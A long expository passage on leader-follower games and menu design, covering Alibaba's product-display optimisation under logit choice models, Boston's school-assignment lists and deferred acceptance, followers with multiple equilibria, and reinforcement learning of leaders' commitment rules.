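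The explanation is plausible, but it is not clear that substitution can account for a gap as large as 28 per cent. The logit method allows for substitution by subtracting an amount z from every price. If z is the revenue per visit, about 5 RMB, it hardly changes the ranking of products that cost around 200 RMB. If most visitors were never going to buy anything, they should not count, and z is larger. Feldman and colleagues dropped 90 per cent of the visits without a purchase when they fitted the model, which leaves average spending of about 43 RMB per visit. Subtracting 43 RMB takes 43 per cent off the score of a product priced at 100 RMB but only 14 per cent off the score of one priced at 300 RMB. The researchers then scaled their estimates down to compensate for having dropped too many visits, so it is hard to say how large z was in practice.

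The way the two systems learned may also have mattered. The machine-learning system learned from each product separately, while the logit model learned which of six products shown together a customer chose, which is closer to the decision the shop has to make. A later test also suggests that what a system is trained to increase matters as much as its accuracy. In a twelve-day live experiment that began in April 2025, *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) compared three recommenders, trained to increase clicks, cart additions and orders respectively. The cart and order recommenders raised sales compared with a simple baseline, but the click recommender did not.

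### Near copies, and what better models cost

The logit model's main weakness is its assumption that a new product draws customers from all other options in proportion to their weights. Suppose the shop shows the products priced at 10 and 8 and adds a copy of the second in another colour. The formula then gives each of the three products a 1/4 probability of selling, and revenue rises from 6 to 6.5. But most customers who want the copy would presumably have bought the original, so revenue should stay close to 6. A shop that relies on the formula may fill a page with versions of the same product.

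In the nested logit model, customers first choose a group of similar products and then a product within it, so near-identical products mainly compete with each other. Feldman and colleagues report that the best display is still easy to compute if everyone who picks a group buys something from it, but NP-hard if they can leave without buying. Another remedy is the Markov chain model, in which a customer arrives wanting one product and, if the shop does not show it, moves on to another with a known probability or leaves. In the survey *Incorporating Discrete Choice Models into Revenue Management Decisions*, Topaloglu (2024) shows how to find the best display in this model using, for each product, the revenue the shop can expect from a customer who wants it.

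The mixed logit model is more general. It divides customers into types, each with its own weights, and with enough types it can approximate any pattern of choice in which people pick what they value most. Under this model, the best display no longer always follows a price cut-off. Talluri and van Ryzin give an example with fares of 410, 110 and 60. Half the customers qualify only for the two higher fares, and they take the 110 if they see it and the 410 if they do not. The other half can afford only the 60. The airline earns the most, 235 per customer, by offering 410 and 60 and hiding the 110. Offering all three earns only 85, and the best display with a price cut-off, the 410 alone, earns 205.

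Finding the best display in the mixed model is NP-hard even with two types of customer. If there are only a few types, fast methods can still get as close to the best revenue as the shop likes. The problem gets much harder with many types. With m types, a shop can always secure 1/m of the best revenue by choosing the display that suits its most valuable type, but according to Topaloglu, guaranteeing much more than that is NP-hard. Alibaba partly avoided the problem by choosing a separate display for each customer, so it only had to allow for what it did not know about that person.

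Showing every product priced at or above some cut-off may be good enough in practice. Suppose that adding a product never makes a customer more likely to choose one of the other options. If the shop replaces the best display with everything priced at p or more, at least as many customers will buy something as would have bought the products priced at p in the best display, and each will pay at least p. This cut-off therefore earns at least as much as the best display earns from those products. With k different prices, the best cut-off must earn at least 1/k of the maximum revenue. *Assortment optimisation under a general discrete choice model* (2016) gives tight guarantees of this kind.

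The logit system's advantage at Alibaba was smaller for sellers whose customers often bought several products at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Assortment Optimization Under the Multivariate MNL Model*, study customers who buy at most one product from each of two categories. They give a fast method that earns at least 74 per cent of the highest possible revenue. They also prove, under a standard assumption about the limits of computation, that when the number of products on display is limited, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of that revenue.

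Researchers often test a display policy on simulated customers who follow the same model used to design it. Gerrits argues in *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026) that this leads to wrong conclusions in research on home delivery, where the menu is a set of delivery times and their prices. This is a good reason to trust the Alibaba result more than the airline simulation, even though the gain in the September test was much smaller.

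### Shops that do not know the weights

A shop with new products has no past sales from which to estimate weights. In *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization*, Ahmadnejadsaein, Bennouna and El Housni (2026) find the display that minimizes the largest possible loss compared with the best display. It contains the products priced above half the highest price, and the shop loses at most half the highest price per customer. With prices of 10, 8 and 5, the shop shows the first two products and loses at most 5 per customer.

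The shop can do better by testing one display on many customers first. Ahmadnejadsaein and colleagues divide the prices and zero into three groups of neighbouring values, so that the widest group is as narrow as possible. The width of that group is the largest loss that can remain after the test. Here the groups are {10, 8}, {5} and {0}, so the remaining loss is at most 2. The shop tests a display of the products priced at 10 and 8. If enough customers buy, it keeps the display, and otherwise it adds the product priced at 5. It only has to know whether customers bought something, not what they bought. With three products, two well-chosen test displays can remove almost all of the loss.

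Testing also costs revenue, because the shop must sometimes show a display that it expects to earn less. *The Revenue Cost of Inference in Online Assortment Optimization* (2025) studies how much revenue a shop must give up to measure the difference between two displays with a given precision.

Newer recommendation systems still bring modest gains. *RedMall* (2026) reports that using a generative recommender to propose candidate products raised the value of sales by 1.08 per cent in a seven-day live test. Researchers have also applied choice models to larger problems. *Huge-Scale Assortment Optimization with Customer Choice* (2026) uses 1.37 million choices that customers of the Japanese retailer ZOZOTOWN made among 1,000 products in one day.

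Some shops are also losing control of the menu, because customers increasingly ask AI assistants to pick a shortlist from the shop's catalogue for them to choose from. El Housni and Ibn Brahim (2026), in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets*, combined 32,400 rankings of real products by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models with simulated customers. Shops that ignored the assistant lost between 2.5 and 11.4 per cent of revenue on average, depending on how many products the shop could offer and the assistant could show. The best response was usually to offer fewer products, sometimes so few that the assistant would show them all. These losses depend on the simulated customers' tastes, and they were much smaller when the assistant's rankings matched those tastes.

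### What customers would rather see

In the logit model, hiding a product can never help customers, because each picks the option they value most and can ignore any others. In the example, hiding the cheapest product raises revenue from 5.75 to 6 but cuts the share of customers who find something to buy from 75 to 67 per cent. The effect on customers is harsher in Talluri and van Ryzin's example, where half the airline's customers pay 410 for a trip they could have had for 110 if the airline hadn't hidden that fare.

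The evidence from the Alibaba experiment is more mixed. Customers of the logit system clicked on 14 per cent more products than customers of the restricted machine-learning system, and they bought more often, so better displays seem to have helped both sides. But the logit system earned the same revenue as the full system from fewer, more expensive purchases. Its customers bought 86,585 products, against 90,033 in a group of almost the same size. This is weak evidence of harm, since more expensive products may be better, and nobody asked the customers whether they were satisfied. Customers could also look through the rest of the seller's shop, so they may still have been able to find products missing from the page.

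A shop may value each sale at an extra amount a because a satisfied customer may return. It can use the same method after adding a to every price. In the example, showing all three products is then worth 5.75 + 0.75a and hiding the cheapest is worth 6 + 0.67a, so the shop should show the cheap product if a is more than 3. An airline with few seats left instead subtracts the value of a seat from every fare, so its cheapest fares disappear first.

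Even a shop that cares only about its customers may have reason to leave some products out. Talluri and van Ryzin mention evidence from psychology that people can become less willing to buy as the number of options grows. The logit model rules this out, because in it every extra product makes a purchase more likely.

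## School places in Boston: menus for families who compete for places

A school has a fixed number of places, whereas Alibaba can show the same product to a million customers and one customer's purchase rarely prevents another's. If a city adds a popular school to more families' menus, more families can compete for the same places. The school a family gets therefore depends on other families' menus as well as its own. Since 2014, Boston has drawn up a separate menu of schools for every home address.

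### A list for every address

From 1988 to 2013 Boston was split into three zones, with 25 to 30 elementary schools in each. A family could apply to any school in its zone, any school within a mile of home and a few schools open to the whole city. Some children travelled as much as ten miles each way, according to *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy* (O'Brien, Hill and Contreras, 2018). Residents complained about the long journeys, the cost of the buses and unequal access to good schools. Attempts at reform failed in 2003 and 2009, and in 2012 the public disliked the city's proposals for 6 to 23 smaller zones.

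The plan that the School Committee adopted in 2013 came from Peng Shi, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It uses the district's division of schools into four tiers, based on the level and growth of their test scores, with Tier 1 the best. A family's list contains:

- every school within a mile of home;
- the two closest Tier 1 schools;
- the four closest schools in Tier 1 or 2;
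- the six closest schools in Tier 1, 2 or 3;
- some others, such as the three closest "option schools" chosen by the district.

These groups overlap, so a family with several good schools nearby gets little from the guarantees. Pathak and Shi (2018) calculate in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work* that the average kindergarten applicant kept about 13 schools from the old list, gained 3 and lost 18.

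In the three-phase form, the city first announces the lists, the priorities and the method of assignment. Each family then ranks as many schools on its list as it likes, and finally a computer assigns the places. Children already at a school come first, then children with an older sibling there, then everyone else in the order of a lottery number. Until 2013, children who lived within a mile of a school also had priority for half of its places. Laverde, who studied Boston's pre-kindergarten applications, cites evidence that this priority hardly affected their chances. The city wanted shorter bus journeys, better access to good schools and a fair distribution of that access, but it could pursue these aims only through the lists and priorities.

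### How deferred acceptance assigns the places

Boston's method is a version of deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose there are three schools, North, Park and Hill, with one place each, and three families with one child each.

| Family | Ranking, best first | Lottery number | Older sibling at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Park, North, Hill | 1 | none |
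| Brown | North, Park, Hill | 3 | Park |
| Clark | North, Park, Hill | 2 | none |

Each child applies to the first school on their list. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next school. Each school then compares its new applicants with the ones it has kept, and may drop a child it had accepted earlier.

1. Adams applies to Park, and Brown and Clark apply to North. North keeps Clark, who has the better lottery number, and rejects Brown.
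2. Brown applies to Park, which keeps Brown because of the sibling and drops Adams.
3. Adams applies to North, which keeps Adams and drops Clark.
4. Clark applies to Park, which rejects Clark in favour of Brown.
5. Clark applies to Hill, which has room. Nobody is left to apply, so all the places become final.

Adams gets North, Brown gets Park and Clark gets Hill. Adams and Brown would both like to swap, but then Brown would have the place at North even though Clark wants it and has a better lottery number. Deferred acceptance never turns a child away from a school that admits somebody with lower priority, so it rules out the swap, and Adams and Brown are each left with the school they like less.

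### Shortening one family's list

Now suppose the city removes one school from one family's list.

| Removed | Adams gets | Brown gets | Clark gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | North | Park | Hill |
| North from Clark's list | Park | North | Hill |
| North from Adams's list | Hill | Park | North |
| Park from Brown's list | Park | Hill | North |

If Clark cannot apply to North, Adams and Brown both get their first choice and Clark is no worse off. If Clark does apply, the application displaces Brown from North, Brown then displaces Adams from Park, and Adams displaces Clark from North, so Clark does not get North either way. If the city instead removes North from Adams's list, Adams gets a third choice rather than a second, and Clark gets a first choice.

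The length of a family's list is therefore a poor guide to how well the family will do. A family that can no longer apply to a distant school also stops competing with families who live near that school for places close to its own home. Boston's plan cut lists in half on average, yet the share of kindergarten applicants who got their first choice rose from 72 to 74 per cent. Some of that rise may only reflect the shorter lists, since a family whose favourite school is no longer available ranks another one first.

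### Why honest ranking is safe

Until 2005 Boston used another method, which *Multi-District School Choice* (2024) calls immediate acceptance. It worked like deferred acceptance except that every acceptance was final. In the example, Adams would take Park in the first round and Clark would take North. Brown would then find Park full and end up at Hill. Brown would have got Park by ranking it first, because of the sibling. Parents who understood this could gain by misreporting their preferences, while parents who didn't could lose out. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes the switch to deferred acceptance.

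Under the present method, Brown can try for North, fail, and still get Park, although Adams applied there first. If the other families' rankings stay fixed, Brown's menu consists of the schools that would admit Brown if Brown listed only that school, which are Park and Hill. Brown's own ranking can't change this menu, and the algorithm gives Brown the school on it that Brown ranks highest, so Brown has no reason to lie. This is the taxation principle again, with a menu that depends on the other families' rankings.

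Because ranking schools honestly is best whatever other families do, families do not have to guess each other's rankings, and the city avoids the multiple equilibria that complicate other games with many followers. The city also gets fairly reliable data on what families want. Ranking only a few schools is still risky, but Pathak and Shi report that many parents do so because they feel confident of getting in. A child who gets none of their choices goes to the nearest school with room, and the share of kindergarten pupils placed this way rose from 2.7 per cent under the old zones to 4.8 per cent under the new plan.

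### Forecasting what families would choose

Before choosing a plan, the city needed to know how families would rank schools from lists they had never seen. It commissioned Pathak and Shi's *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston*, which used families' past rankings to compare the proposals.

They extended the logit model from the previous section to rankings. After a family's first choice, the same formula gives the chances for its second choice among the remaining schools, and so on. If three schools have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the chance that a family ranks them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one-third. A school's weight depends on the walking distance, its test scores, the racial mix of its pupils and a fixed amount for everything else that makes it popular. Some of these effects vary with the family's race and the income of its neighbourhood. In the version they fitted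 to the 2013 rankings, having an older sibling at a school multiplies its weight by about 8, and already being a pupil there multiplies it by about 78.

The outcome depends on who else applies as well as on how a family ranks schools. Pathak and Shi therefore drew a hypothetical set of applicants based on trends from 2010 to 2013, simulated their rankings and lottery numbers, and ran the assignment. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. They published the forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* in January 2014, before families had submitted their choices, so they could not adjust the model to fit the actual outcome.

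Pathak and Shi compared the logit model with a simple rule that needs no estimation. Under the rule, families prefer a school their child or an older sibling already attends, then a better tier, then a shorter walk. Children learning English also prefer programmes designed for them. The table gives the typical error for one of the city's 14 neighbourhoods, calculated by dividing Pathak and Shi's combined error by √14. Access means a child's chance of a place at a Tier 1 or 2 school if the child ranks all such schools first.

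| Forecast | Logit model | Simple rule | Logit model, real applicants | Simple rule, real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, pre-kindergarten (percentage points) | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Access, kindergarten (percentage points) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Unplaced children, pre-kindergarten | 5.9 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Unplaced children, kindergarten | 11.0 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The logit model did better than the simple rule for pre-kindergarten but slightly worse for kindergarten. The last two columns show what the forecasts would have been if Pathak and Shi had known who was going to apply. With that knowledge, the logit model beats the rule in every row. Most of its error disappears for pre-kindergarten access and for unplaced children, but its error for kindergarten access falls by only about a fifth.

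The forecasts of applicants were wrong for ordinary reasons. More children than expected continued from pre-kindergarten into kindergarten, partly because Pathak and Shi had misunderstood how the district records such children. Fewer new families applied, although the number had been rising. Another district office changed its English test, which reduced the number of children eligible for language programmes. The enrolment staff helping with the forecasts had not expected this either.

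Families' tastes, on the other hand, were stable. Refitting the logit model to the 2014 rankings did not improve its forecasts of access and unplaced children. The model was still poor at predicting individual choices, getting the first choice of 54 per cent of pre-kindergarten applicants wrong, compared with 59 per cent for the simple rule. But it was much better than the rule at predicting how many children would want each school, which is what a city needs to know. To make a neighbourhood's predicted first-choice totals for each school match the real ones, one would have to change the predictions for 20 per cent of applicants under the logit model and 41 per cent under the rule. The rule relied too much on tiers, predicting that more than half of families would rank a Tier 1 school first, when fewer than 35 per cent did.

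To see whether the errors mattered for the decision, Pathak and Shi compared eight plans, including the old zones, and checked how often better data would reverse the order of two plans on access, distance or unplaced children. The published method got 16 per cent of these comparisons wrong, and the simple rule got 32 per cent wrong. The errors did matter for pre-kindergarten in the Allston-Brighton neighbourhood. The forecast gave the adopted plan 96 per cent access, slightly more than the plans with 6, 9, 11 or 23 zones. With the 2014 data, the adopted plan gets 78 per cent and those four plans get 86 or 87 per cent. The old zones would have given 72 per cent, so the reform was still an improvement there, but the city might have picked another plan if it had known how many families would apply.

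### Computing the best lists

Boston adopted the best liked of a handful of proposals, but nobody had shown that it was the best possible plan. Ashlagi and Shi (2016), in *Optimal Allocation Without Money*, set out to compute the best plan directly. In their model, the city maximises a mixture of families' average welfare and the welfare of the worst-off group, given the number of places and a limit on transport. The city cannot charge for popular schools, so a family that wants a place very much can't outbid one that is nearly indifferent.

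The city may want to restrict choice because doing so can raise the average benefit to families. Suppose families in two neighbourhoods of equal size all prefer the same school, which has room for half of the children. A place there is worth 3 to a family in the west, where the school is, and 1 to a family in the east. If everyone may apply and a lottery decides, the average benefit is 1. If only western families may apply, it is 1.5, but eastern families get nothing. A city that cares about the worst-off group would give the east some of the places, which it can do by using a lottery to put the school on only some eastern families' lists.

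Real cities have hundreds of small areas and dozens of schools. To make the problem manageable, Ashlagi and Shi first treat each area as if it had a very large number of families, so that individual tastes and lottery numbers average out and the demand for each school is predictable. They then give each school a shadow price, which nobody pays but which measures how much the city's objective would improve if the school had one more place. A school with empty places has a shadow price of zero. Transport gets a shadow price in the same way. For each area, the city picks the list with the largest expected benefit to families minus the average shadow price of the places they would take.

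In the logit model, a family's expected benefit from a list is the logarithm of the total weight of the schools on it. The list's score is that benefit minus the average price of the places families choose. Suppose an area has three schools, each with a weight of 1, and their prices are 0, 0.5 and 3. The first school alone scores log 1 − 0 = 0, the first two score log 2 − 0.25, or about 0.44, and all three score log 3 − 1.17, or about −0.07. The city should leave the third school off the list, because a third of the area's families would choose it and take places that are worth more to others. The best list always contains exactly the schools below some price, whereas the shop shows the products above some price. The computer adjusts the prices until no school is overfull and the buses stay within budget. If two lists are equally good for an area, a lottery can decide which families get which.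 Deferred acceptance then assigns the actual, finite number of children to schools.

Ashlagi and Shi applied this to Boston's data. In their simulations, the computed plan did better than the adopted one on average welfare, fairness between areas and how well families could predict where they would be admitted. Shi later improved on these results in *Optimal Priority-Based Allocation Mechanisms*, which also optimises the priorities and shows that restricting choice can raise pupils' welfare.

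These gains are less certain than the forecasts that Pathak and Shi tested. The simulated families choose according to the same kind of model that produced the lists, a practice Gerrits criticises in research on home delivery. The prices also depend on how many children apply from each area, which was the least accurate part of the 2014 forecast. Lists based on hidden prices would presumably also be hard to explain to a parent whose neighbour has a better one, whereas parents can check the adopted rule with a map.

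### Shorter journeys, unequal chances

In an evaluation commissioned by the school district and published in July 2018, O'Brien and colleagues found that the plan had shortened journeys slightly. The average kindergarten pupil went to school 1.15 miles from home instead of 1.4, and the trip took 9 minutes instead of 10.3. The longest journeys shortened most. A quarter of pupils had travelled more than 1.95 miles before the plan, and a quarter travelled more than 1.45 miles under it. For sixth-graders, who have fewer schools to choose from, the average fell only from 1.8 miles to 1.7.

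The plan did much less for access to good schools. The rules guarantee every family two Tier 1 schools on its list, but not a place at either. To measure real access, O'Brien and colleagues divided each school's places by the number of children who had it on their lists, then added these figures up for each child. A school that has 60 places and is on 100 children's lists counts as 0.6 of a place for each child, or 0.2 if it is on 300 lists. Roxbury, Dorchester and Mattapan, the mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods in the south of the city, have many children and few Tier 1 schools. A kindergarten applicant there had 0.14 of a Tier 1 place, compared with a city average of 0.32.

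| Kindergarten applicants | Tier 1 places per child | Applied in the first round | Got their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.54 | 82% | 82% |
| White | 0.40 | 85% | 81% |
| Latino | 0.31 | 70% | 74% |
| Black | 0.19 | 64% | 70% |

Black children had an average of 2.4 Tier 1 schools on their lists and White children had 3.0, so the lists were not very different. Competition accounted for most of the difference in outcomes. Applying late also mattered, since 89 per cent of families who applied in the first round got their first choice, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of those who applied later. But O'Brien and colleagues calculate that timing alone would have left Black families with a 74 per cent success rate instead of 70.

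The evaluators stress that the plan did not cause these gaps, which existed under the old zones. Under the zones, the southern neighbourhoods had 0.48 places per child in Tier 1 and 2 schools combined, against 0.60 to 0.68 elsewhere. Under the new plan they had 0.50, against at least 0.72. The gap therefore grew by this measure, although the evaluators warn that it is hard to compare across the two systems. They recommend building lists around the competition for places, as Ashlagi and Shi do with their prices, instead of the number of schools.

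The district also made a mistake in building the sixth-grade lists. It started with the closest good schools that had a kindergarten, then removed those without a sixth grade. This left some families, concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, with fewer Tier 1 schools than the policy promised.

The reform also aimed to revive neighbourhood schools, so that children who live near each other would attend school together. But the average neighbourhood still sent its children to as many schools as before. Schools became slightly less mixed by race and neighbourhood, as one would expect when a segregated city asks families to choose closer to home. O'Brien and colleagues did not find the size of this change alarming.

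### The criticism and the city since 2018

Local critics were harsher. Dorchester Reporter's *Report asserts that assignment system fails city's minority students* said the findings showed that the system had worsened segregation and kept Black and Hispanic pupils out of top schools, and the Boston Teachers Union published an article complaining that the evaluation had come four years late. The first charge is partly unfair, since the evaluators found that most of the inequality in access was older than the plan. CommonWealth's *Report on Boston school assignment plan is troubling* made a better point, raised by both supporters and opponents before the reform, that no assignment system can give everyone a good school close to home if some families have no good schools nearby.

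The evaluators agreed, and their main recommendation was to create more good schools and spread them more evenly. The city has mostly responded in this way. The district distributes some of its funds using an "Opportunity Index" based on crime, poverty and adults' education in the areas where pupils live. In October 2026 Mayor Michelle Wu answered new general criticism of the schools by announcing more "hub schools" and new five-year targets (Adame, 2026, *Mayor Wu refutes criticism of Boston public schools, vowing new five-year targets*). Late buses, which the shorter journeys might have reduced, were still a recurring worry for parents that September (Adame and Hassan, 2026, *Parents, students approach Boston's first day of school*).

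The number of children is falling, which changes the game more than a new rule for the lists would. On 2 December 2026 the School Committee voted 6–1 to close three schools, including Charlestown High School (Adame, 2026, *Boston School Committee votes to close Charlestown High School despite backlash*). In *Committee set to vote on plan to close 3 Boston schools*, CBS News (2026) attributed the plan to declining enrolment. High schools are open to the whole city, so closing one removes it from every family's menu, while closing an elementary school mainly affects the lists of families who live nearby. Fewer children also means less competition for the remaining places.

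The leader may change too. The mayor appoints the School Committee, and the city council voted 11–1 the same week to seek a change in how it is governed (Miller 2026, *Council approves home rule petition on school governance*). In October 2026 San Francisco's school board voted 5–2 to limit choice much further by moving to neighbourhood-based enrolment from 2028, although more parents had supported an alternative that kept more choice (Maxwell 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*).

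## Market rules found by reinforcement learning, and followers with several equilibria

Families in Boston can rank schools honestly without guessing what other families will do. In most games with several followers, however, each follower's best choice from the menu depends on what the others choose. The followers' response to the leader is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no follower gains by changing only their own. There may be several equilibria, and the leader's payoff can differ greatly between them.

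### One menu, two equilibria

Suppose a heating company offers two neighbouring factories a menu from which each can choose to connect to a shared heating plant or rent its own boiler. The shared plant is cheap to run only if both connect, so a factory's gain from connecting depends on its neighbour's choice.

| | Neighbour connects | Neighbour rents a boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | 4 | 1 |
| Rent a boiler | 2 | 2 |

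The company earns 10 if both factories connect and nothing otherwise. If each factory expects the other to connect, both do, and the company gets 10. If each expects the other to rent, connecting is worth only 1, so both rent and the company gets nothing. (In a third equilibrium, each factory connects with probability one-third and the company averages about 1.1.)

Several equilibria among followers are a harder problem than a tie between one follower's best replies, which the leader can usually break with a small concession. A factory that expects its neighbour to rent strictly prefers to rent, and would still rent if the company made connecting cheaper by 0.5. Both factories would be better off if both connected, but neither can make that happen alone.

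The company may be able to remove the bad equilibrium by dropping boilers from the menu. If the factories cannot get heat anywhere else and their outside option is worth 0, connecting is worth at least 1 whatever the neighbour does, so both factories connect. If they can rent equally good boilers from somebody else, their outside option is worth 2, and dropping boilers from the menu changes nothing.

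In that case the company can announce a response rule. It promises to pay one factory 1.5 if that factory connects and the other does not. Connecting is now worth at least 2.5 to the first factory, so it connects. The second factory can work this out, so it connects too and gets 4. The company earns 10 and never has to pay. But both factories must believe the promise, which the company would be reluctant to keep because the payment would fall due only when the company had earned nothing.

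### Optimistic and pessimistic leaders

Let y now stand for the list of all the followers' choices, and let N(x) be the set of equilibria possible after the leader's move x. An optimistic leader chooses x to maximise the largest value of u(x, y) over all y in N(x), and a pessimistic leader chooses x to maximise the smallest value. If the heating company could also offer a menu that was certain to earn 3, an optimistic company would still offer the shared plant and expect 10, while a pessimistic one would offer the menu that earns 3.

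*Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) treats the optimistic and pessimistic conventions as the two ends of a range for the leader's payoff. Followers need not agree to help or hurt the leader, but the leader's payoff stays within this range whichever equilibrium they play.

Optimism is easier to defend with one follower, who loses nothing by choosing the reply the leader prefers when two are equally good. Several followers may care a great deal about which equilibrium they play, and may want the one that is worst for the leader. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which two followers each choose left or right and get nothing unless they match, while the leader loses the sum of their gains.

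| Leader's move | Each follower's gain if both choose left | Each follower's gain if both choose right | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 or 6 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 2 or 200 |

An optimistic leader plays B and expects to lose 2. But two followers who can get 100 each by choosing right are unlikely to accept 1 each, so the leader will probably lose 200. A pessimistic leader plays A and loses at most 6.

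Li and colleagues argue that even the pessimistic leader may not be cautious enough, because real followers may stop slightly short of an exact equilibrium. In another of their examples, two followers name numbers a and b, each zero or larger, and each follower gets a/(1 + a) × b/(1 + b). If one number is above zero, the other follower always gains by raising theirs, and there is no largest number to stop at. The only exact equilibrium is therefore for both to name zero, which gives them nothing. But if both name a million, each gets almost 1 and could gain only about a millionth more by raising their own number.

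A leader who considers only the exact equilibrium in that game expects a payoff of 4 from its best move, but the same move gives it about 0 if the followers name very large numbers instead. Li and colleagues therefore define the leader's value as the most it can secure against every near-equilibrium, as the permitted error shrinks to zero. In this game that value is 1, and the leader secures it with a different move. For games in continuous time with random events, they derive equations for this value but leave the rigorous proof to future work.

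The leader may also expect an outcome between the best and the worst. *A characterization of subgame perfect equilibria in single-leader multi-follower games* (Caruso, Ceparano and Quartieri, 2026) gives a small example in which the leader plays P or Q and the followers have the same two equilibria, T and B, after either move. The leader's payoffs are as follows.

| Leader's move | Followers play T | Followers play B |
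|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 1 |

A pessimistic leader plays Q because its worst payoff is then 1 instead of 0. An optimistic leader also plays Q, hoping for 3. But a leader who knows that the followers always play B should play P, which earns 2 instead of 1. It is a subgame perfect equilibrium for the leader to play P and the followers to always play B, because no player can gain by deviating alone at any point in the game.

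Caruso and colleagues prove that, when payoffs vary continuously and the sets of choices are well behaved, an outcome can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when the followers play an equilibrium and the leader's payoff lies between the pessimistic and optimistic values. These values are 1 and 3 here, which rules out only P followed by T. Any payoff in the range is possible because the followers may play the leader's least favourite equilibrium after every other move, and a leader who expects this has no reason to switch. Averboukh's leaders use the same threat against followers.

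The theorem therefore makes no prediction within the range, but a leader who can put probabilities on the equilibria can choose a menu without one. If the heating company thinks there is a probability q that both factories will connect, and that otherwise both will rent, it should offer the shared plant instead of the safe menu when 10q is more than 3.

### Two levels or three

In small games, the leader can list every combination of the followers' choices and check which ones are equilibria. Coniglio and colleagues study larger games in which the leader may commit to a lottery and each follower picks a single option. An optimistic leader can find its best commitment quickly by solving one linear program for each combination. For a pessimistic leader, the problem is easy with one follower but NP-hard with two. With three or more, no fast method can come close to the leader's best payoff in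 all large games, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026), in *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, explain where this gap comes from. A game with one leader and one follower is a two-level (bilevel) problem, because the leader's optimisation contains the follower's. Aussel and colleagues show that, for an optimistic leader, having several followers does not make the problem harder in principle, as researchers had long assumed it did, because a single imaginary follower can replace them all.

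The leader proposes a move and a list giving each follower's choice. For each real follower, the imaginary follower looks for a better choice, assuming that the others stick to the list. If it finds none, the list is an equilibrium. The leader may propose only lists that pass this check. In the heating example, "both connect" passes, but "the first connects and the second rents" fails because the first factory would gain by renting and the second by connecting.

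The method works because an optimistic leader can pick the equilibrium it likes. A pessimistic leader must guard against the equilibrium it likes least, which it would never propose itself. The problem therefore needs a hostile player in the middle to look for the worst equilibrium for the leader, while the imaginary follower at the bottom checks that the proposed choices are an equilibrium. Aussel and colleagues prove that every pessimistic problem can be written in this three-level form, provided that a worst equilibrium exists, or at least one bad enough to violate the leader's requirements. Conversely, they prove that every optimistic three-level problem can be written as a pessimistic problem with only two followers, so the third level is unavoidable in general.

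These three levels are optimisation problems nested inside each other, and the leader can solve all of them before anything happens. They are different from the three phases of announcing, choosing and carrying out, which happen one after another. If the heating company makes no promises, its game has only two phases, in which it offers a menu and the factories choose, but it still faces three levels if it is pessimistic. An electricity company with one customer and a published tariff has three phases but only two levels.

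Aussel and colleagues measured the extra difficulty for games in which all payoffs and constraints are linear, so that followers affect each other only by limiting what the others can do, as when they share a pipeline. Deciding whether an optimistic leader can secure a payoff of at least t is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed move and equilibrium, but finding them may take very long. For a pessimistic leader, the same question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any in Σ₂ᵖ, a class of questions that ask whether some choice is good against every possible reply. Even checking a proposed move is hard in this case, because it requires showing that no equilibrium following the move gives the leader less than t.

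Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains problems harder than any in NP. If so, no efficient translation can turn every pessimistic problem into an optimistic one. With a single follower, the two conventions are equally hard.

The proof uses a game in which the leader removes items from a menu, subject to a budget, and an opponent then fills a knapsack with the most valuable load that the remaining items allow. The leader wants to minimize the value of that load, and deciding how well it can do was already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Aussel and colleagues replace the opponent with two followers, neither of whom cares about the value of the load, and choose the constraints so that every load that fits in the knapsack is an equilibrium. A pessimistic leader assumes the followers will settle on the most valuable one, so it faces the original problem.

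A complexity result of this kind describes the worst case among large games, so a particular pessimistic problem may not be hard. Aussel and colleagues leave computational tests of their reformulations to future work.

### Learning a rule by simulating the followers

A leader that cannot compute the followers' equilibria can simulate followers and learn from their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually takes the better-rewarded actions more often. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train leaders that commit to a rule. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of one decision-maker who acts step by step and sees only part of the situation.

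The difficulty is that the leader's rule affects its reward in two ways. It determines what the leader does, and it also determines how the followers learn to behave. Gerstgrasser and colleagues handle both by putting the followers' learning inside the leader's training. Each training episode has two parts:

1. Simulated followers start afresh and learn how to respond to the leader's current rule. They do so by repeatedly asking what the leader would do in a given situation. The leader answers and earns nothing.
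2. The followers stop learning. They and the leader play the game once from the beginning, and the leader receives its reward.

The leader faces a single long task with the reward at the end, so methods designed for one decision-maker apply, with one restriction. The leader's answer may depend only on what it has seen in the game itself, so it must behave identically in both parts of the episode. Otherwise it could learn to show the followers a generous rule while they are adapting and then play a selfish one, as if firm 1 in the opening duopoly announced an output of 1/2 and then sold 3/8.

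Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, each commitment earns the same average reward in the training task as in the original game against followers who learn in the specified way. The best commitment in the training task is therefore also the best against those followers. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find it.

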